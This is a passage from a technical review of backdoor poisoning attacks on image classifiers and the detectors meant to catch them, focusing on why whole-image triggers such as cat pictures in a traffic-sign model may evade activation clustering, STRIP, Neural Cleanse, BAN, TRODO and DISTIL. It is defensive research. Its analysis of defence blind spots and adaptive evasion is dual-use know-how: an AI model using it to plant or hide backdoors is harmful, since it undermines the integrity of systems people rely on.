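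The researchers trained six networks, each on data that included 250 of these pictures, and used activation clustering to look for them. On average, the smaller groups contained 67 of the 250 pictures (26.8%) and 26.4% of the correctly labelled data. Removing a random quarter of the data would have worked about as well. Two of the networks were ResNet-34 models for GTSRB and CIFAR-10, the same design and datasets as in the main 2021 experiments. For these two, the smaller groups contained 92 and 79 of the 250 pictures, but also about 41% and 38% of all the training data.

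The silhouette score was no more useful, averaging 0.44 for the watermarked networks and 0.42 for the clean ones. The lowest score for a clean network was 0.23, so a defender using Chen and colleagues' threshold would have suspected every clean network.

*DAWN* attributes the failure to the choice of pictures. The network memorises each one as a separate exception, so their activations are scattered among those of ordinary images. Earlier watermarks used key images from a single source far from the training data, which the network might treat as a group. By this reasoning, pictures of cats among traffic signs should be easier to find, but the researchers did not test that. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) gives a similar explanation for why activation clustering largely failed to filter out its watermark images, although its triggers are added to host images.

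Research on label noise addresses a related problem without an attacker. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) defines open-set noise as wrongly labelled images whose true class is not among the classes the classifier is trained to recognise. A cat labelled "stop" in a traffic-sign dataset fits this definition. In *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise*, Albert, Arazo and colleagues (2022) search for such images by clustering each class separately and report better classifiers as a result.

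Albert and colleagues cluster features that a network learned without labels, whereas activation clustering uses the classifier's own activations. This could make a large difference, because the classifier has been trained to give cats and stop signs the same label, "stop", while training without labels gives a network no such reason to represent them alike. Albert and colleagues also note that unrelated images are the dominant kind of noise in pictures collected from the web. A group of odd pictures in one class could therefore come from careless collection rather than an attack, though the defender would probably want to remove it either way.

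Others have tried to recognise unrelated watermark images without clustering. *BlockDoor* (2024), for example, trains a separate classifier to distinguish the task's own images from random pictures.

### Whether cats would form their own group

In the absence of a direct test, the arguments for and against detection are both inferences.

A network can give two images the same label even when their activations are very different, because the label depends only on which class scores highest. A photograph of a cat has little in common with a stop sign, so the easiest way for the network to label both "stop" may be to use different neurons for each. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) reports that in a network with 32 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits with and without a stamped white square, different neurons responded to the marked and ordinary images.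 An unrelated image is even less like the normal data than those stamped digits were.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found that poisoned and clean images formed visibly separate groups in six existing attacks. They offer two possible reasons. One is that the trigger needs a very strong signal to override the features of the image it is added to. This doesn't apply when the trigger is a whole image of a cat, because it isn't added to another image. The other is that the network learns the trigger as a separate rule, with little connection to the main task, which could happen with cat images as easily as with stickers.

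However, Chen and colleagues' explanation for their results implies that unrelated trigger images might not form a separate cluster. They suggest that poisoned images stand apart because they resemble their source class, which the network has learned to distinguish from the target class. The network had no such reason to distinguish the 7s, 8s and 9s that shared one label, and their activations were much less well separated. A network might likewise represent cats labelled "stop" as just another variety of "stop", because no other class requires it to recognise cats.

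This objection is stronger for the left-out-class attack. If "keep right" signs are labelled "keep left" and there is no "keep right" class, training does little to make the network distinguish the two signs, just as it did little to make it distinguish 7s from 9s. Cats differ so much from signs that they might form a separate group even if nothing in the training requires it.

### A few dozen images in a large class

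Even if the cats form a group, k-means may not find it. The CIFAR-10 models of 2021 had 25 trigger images in a class of about 5,000 (0.5%), while the lowest share in Chen and colleagues' successful tests was 10%. K-means reduces the total squared distance between images and the centre of their group, and giving a few images their own group reduces that total very little unless they are extremely far from the rest.

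A simple calculation shows how far. Let *n* be the number of images in the class and *s* the share that are triggers, and let *d* be the distance between the centre of the triggers and the centre of the ordinary images. Separating the two reduces the total by *n* · *s*(1 − *s*) · *d*². The alternative is to divide the ordinary images into two equal halves, with centres a distance *D* apart, which reduces the total by about *n*(1 − *s*) · *D*²/4. K-means should therefore prefer to separate the triggers only if

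*d* > *D* / (2√*s*)

If triggers make up 10% of the images, they need to be about 1.6 times as far from the ordinary images as the two halves are from each other, rising to about 7.1 times at 0.5%. These distances are measured after the reduction to ten numbers, which could exaggerate or remove the difference between cats and other images.

The traffic-sign models are a more favourable case because an average GTSRB class has only about 912 training images. Fifty cats would make up roughly 5% of the class and would need to be only 2.2 times as far away. But GTSRB has repeated frames of each physical sign, and these may form tight groups of their own. In one clean GTSRB network in *DAWN*, the silhouette score averaged 0.76 and the smaller groups held only about 10% of the data. A defender looking for small, well-separated groups would have found many of them without any poison.

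### What happens at low poisoning rates

Two sets of experiments on CIFAR-10 help fill the gap between 0.5% and 10% of the target class poisoned, though all their triggers have to be added to a host image. Qi and colleagues used 150 poisoned images per attack, about 3% of the target class. Activation clustering removed all the poisoned images for the *BadNets* patch, along with 7.1% of the clean images. It removed no poisoned images for two other attacks, including the ordinary blended trigger, and between 30.6% and 33.3% of them for the remaining three.

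Those last figures are averages over three runs, so the method probably found nearly all the poisoned images in one run and none in the other two. The success rates after retraining fit this reading. For one of the three attacks, the rate fell from 93.6% to 62.2%, almost exactly two-thirds of its original value. If so, the method would usually not help a defender with one dataset.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, stamped a small white square on 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The target class has a tenth of the images, so poison made up about 9%, 33% or 50% of that class. The method caught 92% and 96% of the poisoned images at the two lower levels but none at the highest, where the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang's version flags the smaller group only if it holds at most 35% of the class, and at the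 highest level the poison made up half.

| Trigger images | Share of the target class | Relative distance needed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 traffic signs in a CIFAR-10 class | 0.5% | 7.1 | Not tested |
| Six host-embedded attacks on CIFAR-10 (Qi and colleagues) | About 3% | 2.9 | 100% for one, 0% to 33% for five |
| 50 cats in an average GTSRB class | About 5% | 2.2 | Not tested |
| White square on CIFAR-10 (Tamang) | About 9% | 1.7 | 92% |
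| Inverted pixels on digits (Chen and colleagues) | 10% | 1.6 | Nearly 100% |

The pattern agrees with the calculation, although the attacks and networks also differ. If the pattern continues below 3%, activation clustering would probably miss the 25 images in a CIFAR-10 class unless they were far more distinctive than any of these triggers.

Tamang's clean runs also show k-means splitting a class along ordinary variation. The method raised no alarm in three of five runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images in the other two. With 5,000 images per class, these counts are consistent with one class in each run splitting roughly one-third to two-thirds, just inside the 35% limit. Tamang does not explain the false alarms.

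The two-way split seems to be a bigger problem than the activations. Qi and colleagues also ran SPECTRE, which rescales a class's activations to exaggerate unusual directions, on the same six attacks. It removed at least 96% of the poisoned images each time. When they reduced the blended attack to 50 images, about 1% of the class, SPECTRE still removed 84%. A method that allows the number of groups to vary might also help, since 25 cats could then form a third group. Guo and colleagues describe one such replacement for k-means. Another team developed it because the two-way split could not isolate a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Neither alternative appears to have a published test on whole, unrelated images.

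### The retraining score without a source class

If k-means does isolate the cat images, the defender trains a new network without them and then uses it to classify them. The new network would label a stop sign with a sticker as "stop", but no traffic-sign class is correct for a cat, so it will give the cat images whatever labels fit best.

The retraining score may still work. Aiken and colleagues' laundered CIFAR-10 model, which labelled 23% of the handwritten "1"s "airplane" (the owner's chosen label) and 52% "ship", gives an idea of how such answers might be distributed. The score would be

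23 / 52 ≈ 0.44

This is below 1, so the defender would correctly treat the group as poisoned. The score falls below 1 whenever the new network predicts another class more often than the target. If every class were equally likely to be the most common prediction, the target would be it only one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in 43 on GTSRB.

However, the classes are not equally likely. At one point in training, one of Aiken and colleagues' clean models labelled 52% of the handwritten "1"s as "airplane". No other class could have had more than 48%, so the score would have been at least 1.08 and the group would have passed as legitimate. The left-out-class attack is likely to cause this error more often, because the target class resembles the trigger. A new network with no automobile class may well label most automobiles "truck", and the defender would conclude that they belonged in that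 class.

Even when the defence correctly flags poisoned examples, the repair can go wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest either deleting the poisoned examples and retraining from scratch, or relabelling them with their source class and training the existing network a little further. On poisoned digits, the second option needed 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while retraining from scratch needed 80 through the full data. But the handwritten "1"s have no source class, and the score would point to "ship". Relabelling them would teach the model to classify handwritten "1"s as ships, which replaces one backdoor with another. The defender should delete such images instead.

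None of this helps if the cats end up in a group with hundreds of real signs. The new network will give most of those signs their old label, so the score will be high however it labels the cats.

### Attacks that blur the groups, and recent use

An attacker who knows about this kind of defence can also try to keep the groups from separating. Qi and colleagues built two such attacks, both with host-embedded triggers. Activation clustering removed none of the poisoned images from either attack, and SPECTRE removed at most 6.9%. The attacks became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images grew towards 1,000. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that activation clustering also failed at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, where the silhouette scores were too similar to reveal the backdoor.

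Despite these results, the method may still be useful against attackers who don't try to evade it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and describes defences that rely on separate groups in a network's inner layers as effective against a broad range of attacks.

Researchers still use activation clustering, mostly as a baseline. *SAGE* (2026), for example, compares it with a new method for cleaning training data. Abad and colleagues did not include activation clustering in their 2025 experiments, but they tested Spectral Signatures, a related method that removes the examples that stand out most along the main direction of variation in a class. After this filtering, attacks on CIFAR-100 still succeeded 41% of the time on average when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 20% was poisoned.

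Activation clustering has done poorly outside image classification too. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that the method either missed many poisoned examples or discarded much of the clean data, depending on the settings. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, its best F1 score was 0.40 out of 1. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that are caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

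## Whole-image triggers that resemble the training data

An image of a cat shown to a traffic-sign classifier differs from a sticker trigger in that it isn't added to a host image and looks nothing like the training data. When a defence misses the cat, either difference could be the reason. Three earlier attacks help to separate the two because their triggers are also whole images, but of the kind the classifier was built for, such as a face given to a face-recognition system.

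### One picture as the key

The single-picture attack that Harikumar and colleagues used for comparison comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. The attacker picks one photograph of a face, the key, and wants the system to identify it as somebody else. Any slightly noisy copy of the key *k* should work as a trigger:

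Σ(*k*) = {clip(*k* + *δ*) : every value in *δ* is between −5 and 5}

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the noise is barely visible, and "clip" keeps the result within that range.

Chen and colleagues took one photograph of a face, the key, and added five noisy copies of it, labelled as a different person, to about 600,000 training photographs of 1,283 people. In all ten runs, the network gave the chosen label to the key and to 20 new noisy copies of it. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without the attack. They did not test new photographs of the same person, so the network may have learned to recognise that photograph rather than the person's face.

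They also tried three simple defences. Counting the images per label didn't help, because the counts were already uneven in the clean data. Discarding the 5% of training images farthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones, since a mislabelled face is still an ordinary face image. Finally, they took a network whose first 37 layers had been trained on clean data and retrained only the last layer on the poisoned data. Five poisoned images were still enough for a 100% attack success rate.

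### Rare examples of a known class

CIFAR-10 contains airplanes but none in the colours of Southwest Airlines. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest planes and trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to call them trucks. (This is Hongyi Wang, not the Wang of Neural Cleanse.) They call such images edge cases, meaning images *x* whose probability under the task's own distribution is small but not zero:

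0 < *P*(*x*) ≤ *p*, for some small *p*

They excluded images with zero probability, saying that out-of-distribution inputs are easier to detect. The unrelated-image attack of 2021 uses the kind of image they excluded.

Wang and colleagues tested five defences for federated learning, in which participants jointly train one model. One of them, Krum, keeps only the participant's update closest to the others. An attacker who could only choose their own training images got past two of the defences, one that shrinks large updates and one that takes a kind of median, but usually failed against Krum and its variant Multi-Krum. An attacker who could also control how their copy of the model was trained got past all five.

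Krum also never selected updates from ten honest participants who held pictures of Southwest planes with the correct label. This suggests that it rejects updates trained on unusual pictures, whatever their labels. If so, a participant who trained on cats in a traffic-sign project might stand out even more, although nobody appears to have tested this.

The honest participants' Southwest images also weakened the backdoor, because the model learned the correct label from them. The attack was still fairly strong when honest participants held half of the Southwest images. Honest participants in a traffic-sign project could not weaken a backdoor triggered by a cat image this way, because no traffic-sign label is correct for a cat.

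Wang and colleagues did not run Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning, STRIP or activation clustering. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), which studies attacks on a subgroup of the task's own data, considers activation clustering and reports that common defences of this kind can fail.

### One chosen image and correctly labelled poison

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a model to misclassify one particular image that the attacker could not alter, without mislabelling anything in the training data. Suppose the image *t* shows an airplane and the attacker wants the label "frog". The attacker takes a picture of a frog, *b*, and looks for a nearly identical picture that minimises

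‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *φ* gives the activations just before the output layer. The first term pulls the frog image's activations towards those of the airplane, and the second keeps the image looking like a frog. Someone checking the data would correctly label the result "frog". A network trained on it may extend its "frog" region far enough to include the airplane.

Shafahi and colleagues needed just one poisoned image when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. Their attack worked on all 1,099 images they tried in a task of telling dogs from fish. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every one of them, however unusual.

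Retraining all the layers made the attack much harder, because the network learned to separate the poisoned frog from the airplane again. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images and overlaid each with a copy of the chosen image at 30% opacity. This raised the success rate to about 60% when the goal was to have a bird classified as a dog. In this version, the poisoned training images combined the trigger with host images, but the trigger itself was still a whole, unaltered photograph.

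A defender with the training data can do well against this kind of poison. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared each training image with the *k* images whose activations were most similar, and discarded it if its label differed from the most common label among them. The altered frogs have activations similar to those of airplanes, so most of their neighbours are labelled as airplanes and the filter discards the frogs. It removed 799 of 800 poisoned images made by Shafahi and colleagues' method, and only 0.6% of the clean ones. It also removed all 510 poisoned images from a later attack, the convex polytope, which surrounds the chosen image with poisoned ones, along with 4.3% of the clean images.

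Discarding the images farthest from their class average was less reliable, removing 395 of the 800 and 509 of the 510. Peri and colleagues did not test activation clustering, but they expected it to struggle with the convex polytope attack because the poisoned images need not form a group. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) introduced a refinement of that attack that survived both filters better, and notes that an attacker could adapt to either filter.

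### CLEAR and the search for pockets

None of these data filters helps a buyer who has only the finished model. Zhu, Ning and colleagues addressed that case in *CLEAR* (ICCV 2021). They tested "sample-targeted" backdoors, which work on one image or a few. Their simplest attack adds a picture of a car to the training data with the label "cat". Their other attacks use correctly labelled poison, as Shafahi and colleagues did.

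They first ran Neural Cleanse and GangSweep, which searches for triggers with a generative network. Both methods recovered a recognisable trigger from a model with a white-square backdoor, but from a model with the mislabelled car they produced something like a universal perturbation, a noise pattern that changes the label of most images. A search on a clean model gives similar noise, so the results gave no reason to flag the car model.

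Neural Cleanse, GangSweep, STRIP and ABS also detected none of the backdoors in the main experiments, for any attack or dataset. ABS looks for individual neurons that can force a label.

CLEAR looks for the dent that such a backdoor leaves in the boundary between two classes. Zhu and colleagues reason that the activations for the mislabelled car still resemble those for other cars. To call it a cat, the network has to carve out a small pocket of "cat" surrounded by "car". The search for a pocket works as follows:

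1. Choose a possible original class *s* and a possible target class *t*.
2. Take the activations of five clean images that the model confidently assigns to *s*. Call these anchors *a*₁ to *a*₅, and their average *ā*.
3. Adjust the anchors until the model assigns all five to *s* but assigns *ā* to *t*.

The adjustment minimises

(1/5) Σ *ℓ*(*s*, *f*(*aᵢ*)) + *ℓ*(*t*, *f*(*ā*)) + (*α*/5) Σ ‖*aᵢ* − *ā*‖²

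where *f* is the rest of the network and *ℓ* is the classification loss. The last term keeps the anchors close together, so that they enclose a small region. The defender repeats the search from different starting points for every pair of classes and treats the model as backdoored if more than half of the searches succeed. To repair it, the defender retrains the model briefly on clean images and on the pocket points, labelled *s*.

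The table covers three of the five attacks on small images. The last three columns show the share of models in which the backdoor still worked after each repair.

| Attack | Layers retrained on the poison | Detected by CLEAR | After Fine-Pruning | After retraining on clean images | After CLEAR's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mislabelled image | Last | 95.0% | 70.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| One mislabelled image | All | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 40.0% |
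| Altered images, correctly labelled | Last | 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Altered images, correctly labelled | All | 90.0% | 100% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Several views of one car | Last | 93.8% | 100% | 90.0% | 8.8% |
| Several views of one car | All | 87.1% | 100% | 92.8% | 15.7% |

CLEAR's lowest detection rate was 60%, for mislabelled images from ImageNet when all the layers were retrained. The detection rates are hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Clean classifiers also make mistakes, some of which may look like pockets.

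Fine-Pruning is supposed to end with retraining on clean images, yet it did worse than that retraining alone in five of the six rows and no better in the other. Zhu and colleagues describe it only as removing redundant neurons, so they may have omitted or weakened the retraining, as Harikumar and colleagues seem to have done. Where the attacker retrained only the last layer, pruning had little chance of working anyway, because all the earlier neurons came from a clean model and none could have been set aside for the trigger.

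### Host or distribution

Neural Cleanse seems to miss whole-image triggers more because they have no host image than because their subject is unfamiliar. It failed on both a car in a CIFAR-10 model and a cat in a traffic-sign model, so a trigger can escape it without leaving the training distribution. The missing host may not be quite the right explanation, because Neural Cleanse also misses noise spread over a whole host image. None of these triggers provides a small change that works on every picture.

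STRIP's failure against Zhu and colleagues' triggers is harder to explain. They attribute it to the triggers coming from the same distribution as clean images, but that can't be the whole reason, since STRIP also accepted nearly all the traffic signs that Harikumar and colleagues showed to CIFAR-10 models. The lack of a host doesn't guarantee failure either, since STRIP caught about half of the single-picture triggers in the 2021 experiment. The network in that experiment had trained on noisy copies of the key, whereas Zhu and colleagues' simplest attack adds only the mislabelled image itself. How firmly the network has learned the picture may matter more than the picture's distribution or the lack of a host.

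Chen and colleagues trained networks on faces blended with a picture of Hello Kitty and found that the picture alone always produced the target label. STRIP would blend that picture with clean faces, recreating the images the network had trained on. It would probably catch the trigger, as it caught a blended Hello Kitty on CIFAR-10. If so, a trigger escapes STRIP because the network learned it without a host image, and showing it alone at test time makes little difference.

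A trigger's resemblance to the training data probably matters more to defences that compare an image with its neighbours, which may catch unrelated images more easily. In the activations of a cleanly trained network, a cat labelled "stop" would have a mix of signs as neighbours, and Peri and colleagues' filter would discard it unless stop signs were the most common among them. A "keep right" sign labelled "keep left", as in the left-out-class attack, would probably have "keep left" signs as neighbours and pass the filter.

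CLEAR is likely to have the opposite weakness. It searches for a trigger surrounded by images of its original class, and a cat has no original class in a traffic-sign model. Detection was somewhat worse when the attacker retrained all the layers, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the trigger moving away from its class. They also argue that an attacker cannot avoid making a pocket without causing obvious errors on normal images. That argument doesn't apply to cats, because a traffic-sign model can assign every cat to "stop" and still read signs correctly.

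The Fine-Pruning results do not favour either explanation. The defence mostly failed on both kinds of whole image, and neither team tested it on a stamped patch in the same networks.

No published experiment on these defences appears to change only the host or only the distribution. Zhu and colleagues compare the white square with the car, which changes the host but also the size of the trigger and the number of images it affects. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (Mi, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies mislabelled images, stamped patterns and natural features such as green cars, but these also differ in several ways. Its defence compares participants' updates instead of examining a finished model.

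The 2021 experiment comes closest to changing only the distribution the triggers come from, because neither of its attacks uses a host image. STRIP accepted more of the left-out-class triggers than of the unrelated images on GTSRB, but fewer on CIFAR-10. But Harikumar and colleagues had only one left-out-class model per dataset. That model also had a different target class, one fewer label and a different number of trigger images per batch.

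Shafahi and colleagues varied how typical the trigger was while keeping the rest of the attack much the same, but they didn't test a defence. With 50 poisoned frogs, the attack succeeded on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean model was least sure about, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones. If the 53% comes from 30 trials, as in their other tests, the gap could be due to chance. The clean model had labelled even the unusual airplanes correctly, so the least typical triggers tested were still fairly close to the training data.

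## Newer detectors and what they have been tested on

Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to an ordinary picture, so it relies on two assumptions that a whole-image trigger breaks: that the trigger is small, and that it is added to another image. Many later detectors, including CLEAR, drop the first assumption, but a detector can allow for triggers of any size and still rely on the second.

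### The state of the art at the end of 2026

There is no agreed ranking of defences. Abad and colleagues' 2025 survey tested 16 of them in more than 3,000 experiments, favouring methods from 2022 to 2024 with public code and keeping the default settings. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD gave the best balance between stopping attacks and keeping clean accuracy. PDB acts during training, while NAD repairs a finished model by retraining it to match the inner layers of a clean one. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift worked, and it acts on the data before training. A buyer with only a finished model could use NAD, but not PDB or Metasift.

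The survey also shows that the standard tests change slowly. The newest of the five attacks that defence papers use most dates from 2021, as does the newest of the five most common baseline defences. Only about 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows about the defence.

Abad and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse with Unicorn and BAN, two newer detectors that scan trained models. They did not test TRODO or DISTIL, two other recent detectors of this kind.

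Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) show most clearly in *BAN* how far Neural Cleanse has fallen behind newer detectors. For each of three network designs, they trained 20 CIFAR-10 models per attack and 20 clean models. The table combines results from the three designs, so each percentage is out of 60 models.

| Models | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by Unicorn | Flagged by BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
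| Stamped patch (*BadNets*) | 93% | 82% | 98% |
| Blended image | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| Slight warping of the picture (WaNet) | 57% | 92% | 98% |
| A different pattern for each host (input-aware) | 0% | 73% | 98% |
| Slight changes to the colours (BPP) | 15% | 67% | 97% |
| Clean | 0% | 33% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse is still good at finding the patches it was designed for and raised no false alarms here, but it found none of the 60 input-aware models. Unicorn covers more kinds of trigger but flagged a third of the clean models. Xu and colleagues suggest that newer methods can do worse on simple patches because they rely on strong traces in the network's activations, and a patch leaves weak ones.

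STRIP and activation clustering now serve mostly as baselines. Fine-Pruning remains more competitive, since Dunnett and colleagues found no newer pruning method with better median results.

### BAN: disturbing the weights

BAN detects backdoors by perturbing the model rather than the image. The defender multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, chosen to make the model as wrong as possible on clean images. The resulting errors should spread over many classes in a clean model, but Xu and colleagues expect them to concentrate on the target class in a backdoored one, because the perturbation activates the neurons that the backdoor uses.

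The result varied from one search to the next, so they added a second step. A mask *m* covers the activations just before the output layer and divides them into those that the model needs for the correct label and the rest. The defender chooses *m* to minimise

*ℓ*(*m*) − *ℓ*(1 − *m*) + *λ* · |*m*|

where *ℓ*(*m*) is the loss on clean images when only the activations selected by *m* reach the output layer. The last term keeps the mask small, because otherwise the search could simply select everything. The defender then runs clean images through the disturbed model using only the leftover activations, 1 − *m*. If the predictions concentrate on one label, BAN flags the model.

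BAN was right about 97.2% of the 360 models in the comparison, while Neural Cleanse was right about 60.6%. BAN needed clean images equal to 1% of the training set, or 500 for CIFAR-10, and took about a minute to check a ResNet-18 model trained on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues also report that it withstood two attacks designed to give triggered and clean images similar activations.

BAN never places a trigger on a host image, so it seems the most promising of the three newer scanners for a backdoor triggered by cats, though nobody appears to have tried it. It assumes that disturbing the weights can push ordinary traffic signs towards the target class. If the network recognises cats with neurons that stay at zero on every sign, a small multiplicative change to the weights may not activate them. BAN may still work, because Gu and colleagues' sticker also had its own neurons and BAN finds such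 patches reliably. The left-out-class attack could be harder to detect, because a network that labels automobiles "truck" may have learned a broad truck class, with no separate route to the label for BAN to expose.

### TRODO: making a model confident about unrelated pictures

In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024) introduced TRODO, which tests a classifier on pictures unrelated to its task. A classifier should be unsure about such pictures. The researchers argue that backdoor training leaves "blind spots", where the model is confident about inputs unlike anything in its clean training data. A small change to an unrelated picture should therefore raise confidence more easily in a backdoored model than in a clean one.

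Let *c*(*x*) be the highest probability that the model gives to any class for picture *x*. For each of *n* out-of-distribution pictures, TRODO searches for a small change *δᵢ* that raises this number as much as possible. The model's score is the average rise:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ [*c*(*xᵢ* + *δᵢ*) − *c*(*xᵢ*)]

The defender uses a separate clean model to set a limit on the size of the changes and to decide what score is suspicious. The limit is the smallest one that brings the clean model's confidence to about 0.5. The search doesn't aim for a particular label, so the defender doesn't have to repeat it for every class.

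The pictures work best when they are fairly close to the model's task. A defender who has some clean images makes the pictures by heavily distorting those images. Without clean images, a version called TRODO-Zero uses distorted photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a general collection. On CIFAR-10 models, detection accuracy was 96.8% when the pictures came from STL-10, a set of object photographs, but 78.7% when they were small images of clothing.

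Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on eight attacks and five datasets. Half of the models in each test were clean, so guessing would give 50%. When every trigger led to a single target class, the results were:

| Scanner | GTSRB | Average over five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 62.8% | 55.0% |
| TRODO-Zero | 84.8% | 79.4% |
| TRODO | 96.6% | 90.7% |

A traffic-sign model that labels cats "stop" is confident about pictures unlike its ordinary training data, which seems to be the kind of blind spot TRODO is designed to find. Whether TRODO would find it probably depends on how broad the trigger is. The researchers assume that a clean model's confidence on unrelated pictures starts near one divided by the number of classes, or about 0.02 for GTSRB. If a backdoored model responds only to cats, its confidence on most other pictures should start almost as low. A small change to those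 pictures might make the model treat some of them as cats, and its confidence would then show the sharp rise that TRODO is designed to detect.

But if the model has learned something closer to "not a traffic sign", as Berta and colleagues' results suggest it might, an unrelated picture could start with a confidence of 0.9, which could then rise by at most 0.1. The model would look safer than a clean one. A defender could avoid this mistake by also checking the starting confidence and the label the model gives unrelated pictures.

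Mirzaei and colleagues also tested TRODO against attackers who know about it. One attacker trained the model to be more confident about out-of-distribution pictures and less confident about ordinary ones, which lowered TRODO's average accuracy only from 90.7% to 85.3%. The researchers attribute the small drop to TRODO's random distortions, which an attacker cannot easily anticipate. However, all these models had host-embedded triggers.

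The small number of cats may also make the backdoor harder to detect. Mirzaei and colleagues proved that, for simple networks, a model's sensitivity to small changes grows at least in proportion to the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Their proof covers triggers added to a host image. If the relationship also holds for whole images, 50 cats among 39,209 traffic signs may leave only a weak signal.

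TRODO-Zero might do better than the full method here, despite its lower average, because its distorted photographs probably have more in common with a cat than distorted traffic signs do.

### DISTIL: generating a trigger with a diffusion model

DISTIL returns to trigger inversion but restricts the search to pictures that look natural. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, wanted to avoid a common problem with searching pixel by pixel, which is that the result may be a noise pattern that fools any classifier, clean or not. (Hossein Mirzaei led both projects.) The procedure is as follows:

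1. Choose a source class and a target class.
2. Start from random noise and let the diffusion model form a picture in 50 steps. At each step, steer it towards pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class instead of the source class. Add some random noise to discourage fragile solutions.
3. Keep the picture if the classifier, shown it alone, is highly confident in the target class. Otherwise start again, up to five times.
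4. Add the picture to ordinary images of the source class and measure how far the predictions move towards the target.

If *δ* is the generated picture, the score for the pair of classes is the average over the ordinary images *x* of

*P*(target | *x* + *δ*) − *P*(source | *x* + *δ*)

DISTIL flags a model if any pair of source and target classes scores above a threshold. A GTSRB model has 43 × 42 = 1,806 such pairs. For each target class, a faster version tries only the source class whose activations differ most from the target's. On the slowest set of models, this cut the average time from 14.4 hours to 0.2 hours but lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 75.6%.

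The full DISTIL method correctly identified 88.5% of the models as clean or backdoored in tests based on *BackdoorBench*. On GTSRB, it named the correct target class 72% of the time, compared with an average of 42% for Neural Cleanse. It also averaged 81.4% on TrojAI, a US government benchmark in which many of the models classify artificial traffic signs. The supplement to *DISTIL* labels the TrojAI figures differently, as the chance that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one. That would be a more generous measure, because it doesn't require the defender to choose a threshold.

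An older inversion method, K-Arm, beat DISTIL on the two easiest sets of TrojAI models (91.3% to 83.1% and 90.0% to 82.9%), but DISTIL did much better on the hardest set (80.4% to 61.7%).

A detector's reported accuracy can vary widely between papers. In the *DISTIL* tests, TRODO averaged about 81% on CIFAR-10 and 79% on GTSRB, compared with 91.0% and 96.6% in its own paper. The gap is even larger for BTI-DBF, another inversion method. Mirzaei and colleagues report 85.7% accuracy on blended triggers, whereas Xu and colleagues found that its original version caught none of their 20 models with such triggers. Neither paper compares BAN with DISTIL, so it is unclear which is better even on ordinary triggers.

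DISTIL's first three steps don't need a host image. Its default generator was trained on about 64 million images, so it can presumably draw a cat, and a traffic-sign model backdoored with a cat trigger should confidently classify that cat as "stop". But the generator might instead draw a stop sign, which any clean model would also classify as "stop".

The fourth step separates a real backdoor from an ordinary stop sign by checking whether the picture still produces the label when added to other images. DISTIL probably misses the cat trigger at this step. STRIP accepted most of Harikumar and colleagues' triggers because they stopped controlling the label once blended with clean pictures. DISTIL adds its picture at full strength, which might help, but the 2021 models were not trained on mixtures of cats and signs. A person who looked at the generated pictures before the fourth step might notice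 a cat labelled "stop", but examining 1,806 pictures this way would be slow, and *DISTIL* does not test it.

### Varied triggers and alternative triggers

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes TRIM, which cleans each incoming image. TRIM divides the image into regions, erases them one at a time and fills each gap from the surroundings. If this changes the model's label, TRIM treats the region as part of a trigger and removes it. The defender needs neither clean images nor access to the model's weights.

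Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. It was weakest against input-aware triggers, which still worked 16.3% of the time. The tests cover a narrower range of trigger sizes than the title implies. The main comparison uses triggers of 3 by 3 pixels and a test of larger ones uses 7 by 7, so these triggers cover at most about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. Other tests include several separate triggers and patterns that vary between images.

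By default, TRIM ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, because that region is probably the main subject. A cat used as a trigger usually is the main subject. Erasing a smaller region, such as an ear, would still leave a picture of a cat, so the label would probably not change. Raising the limit would not solve the problem either, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy count a repair as successful when the model recovers the picture's true label, and a traffic-sign model has no true label for a cat.

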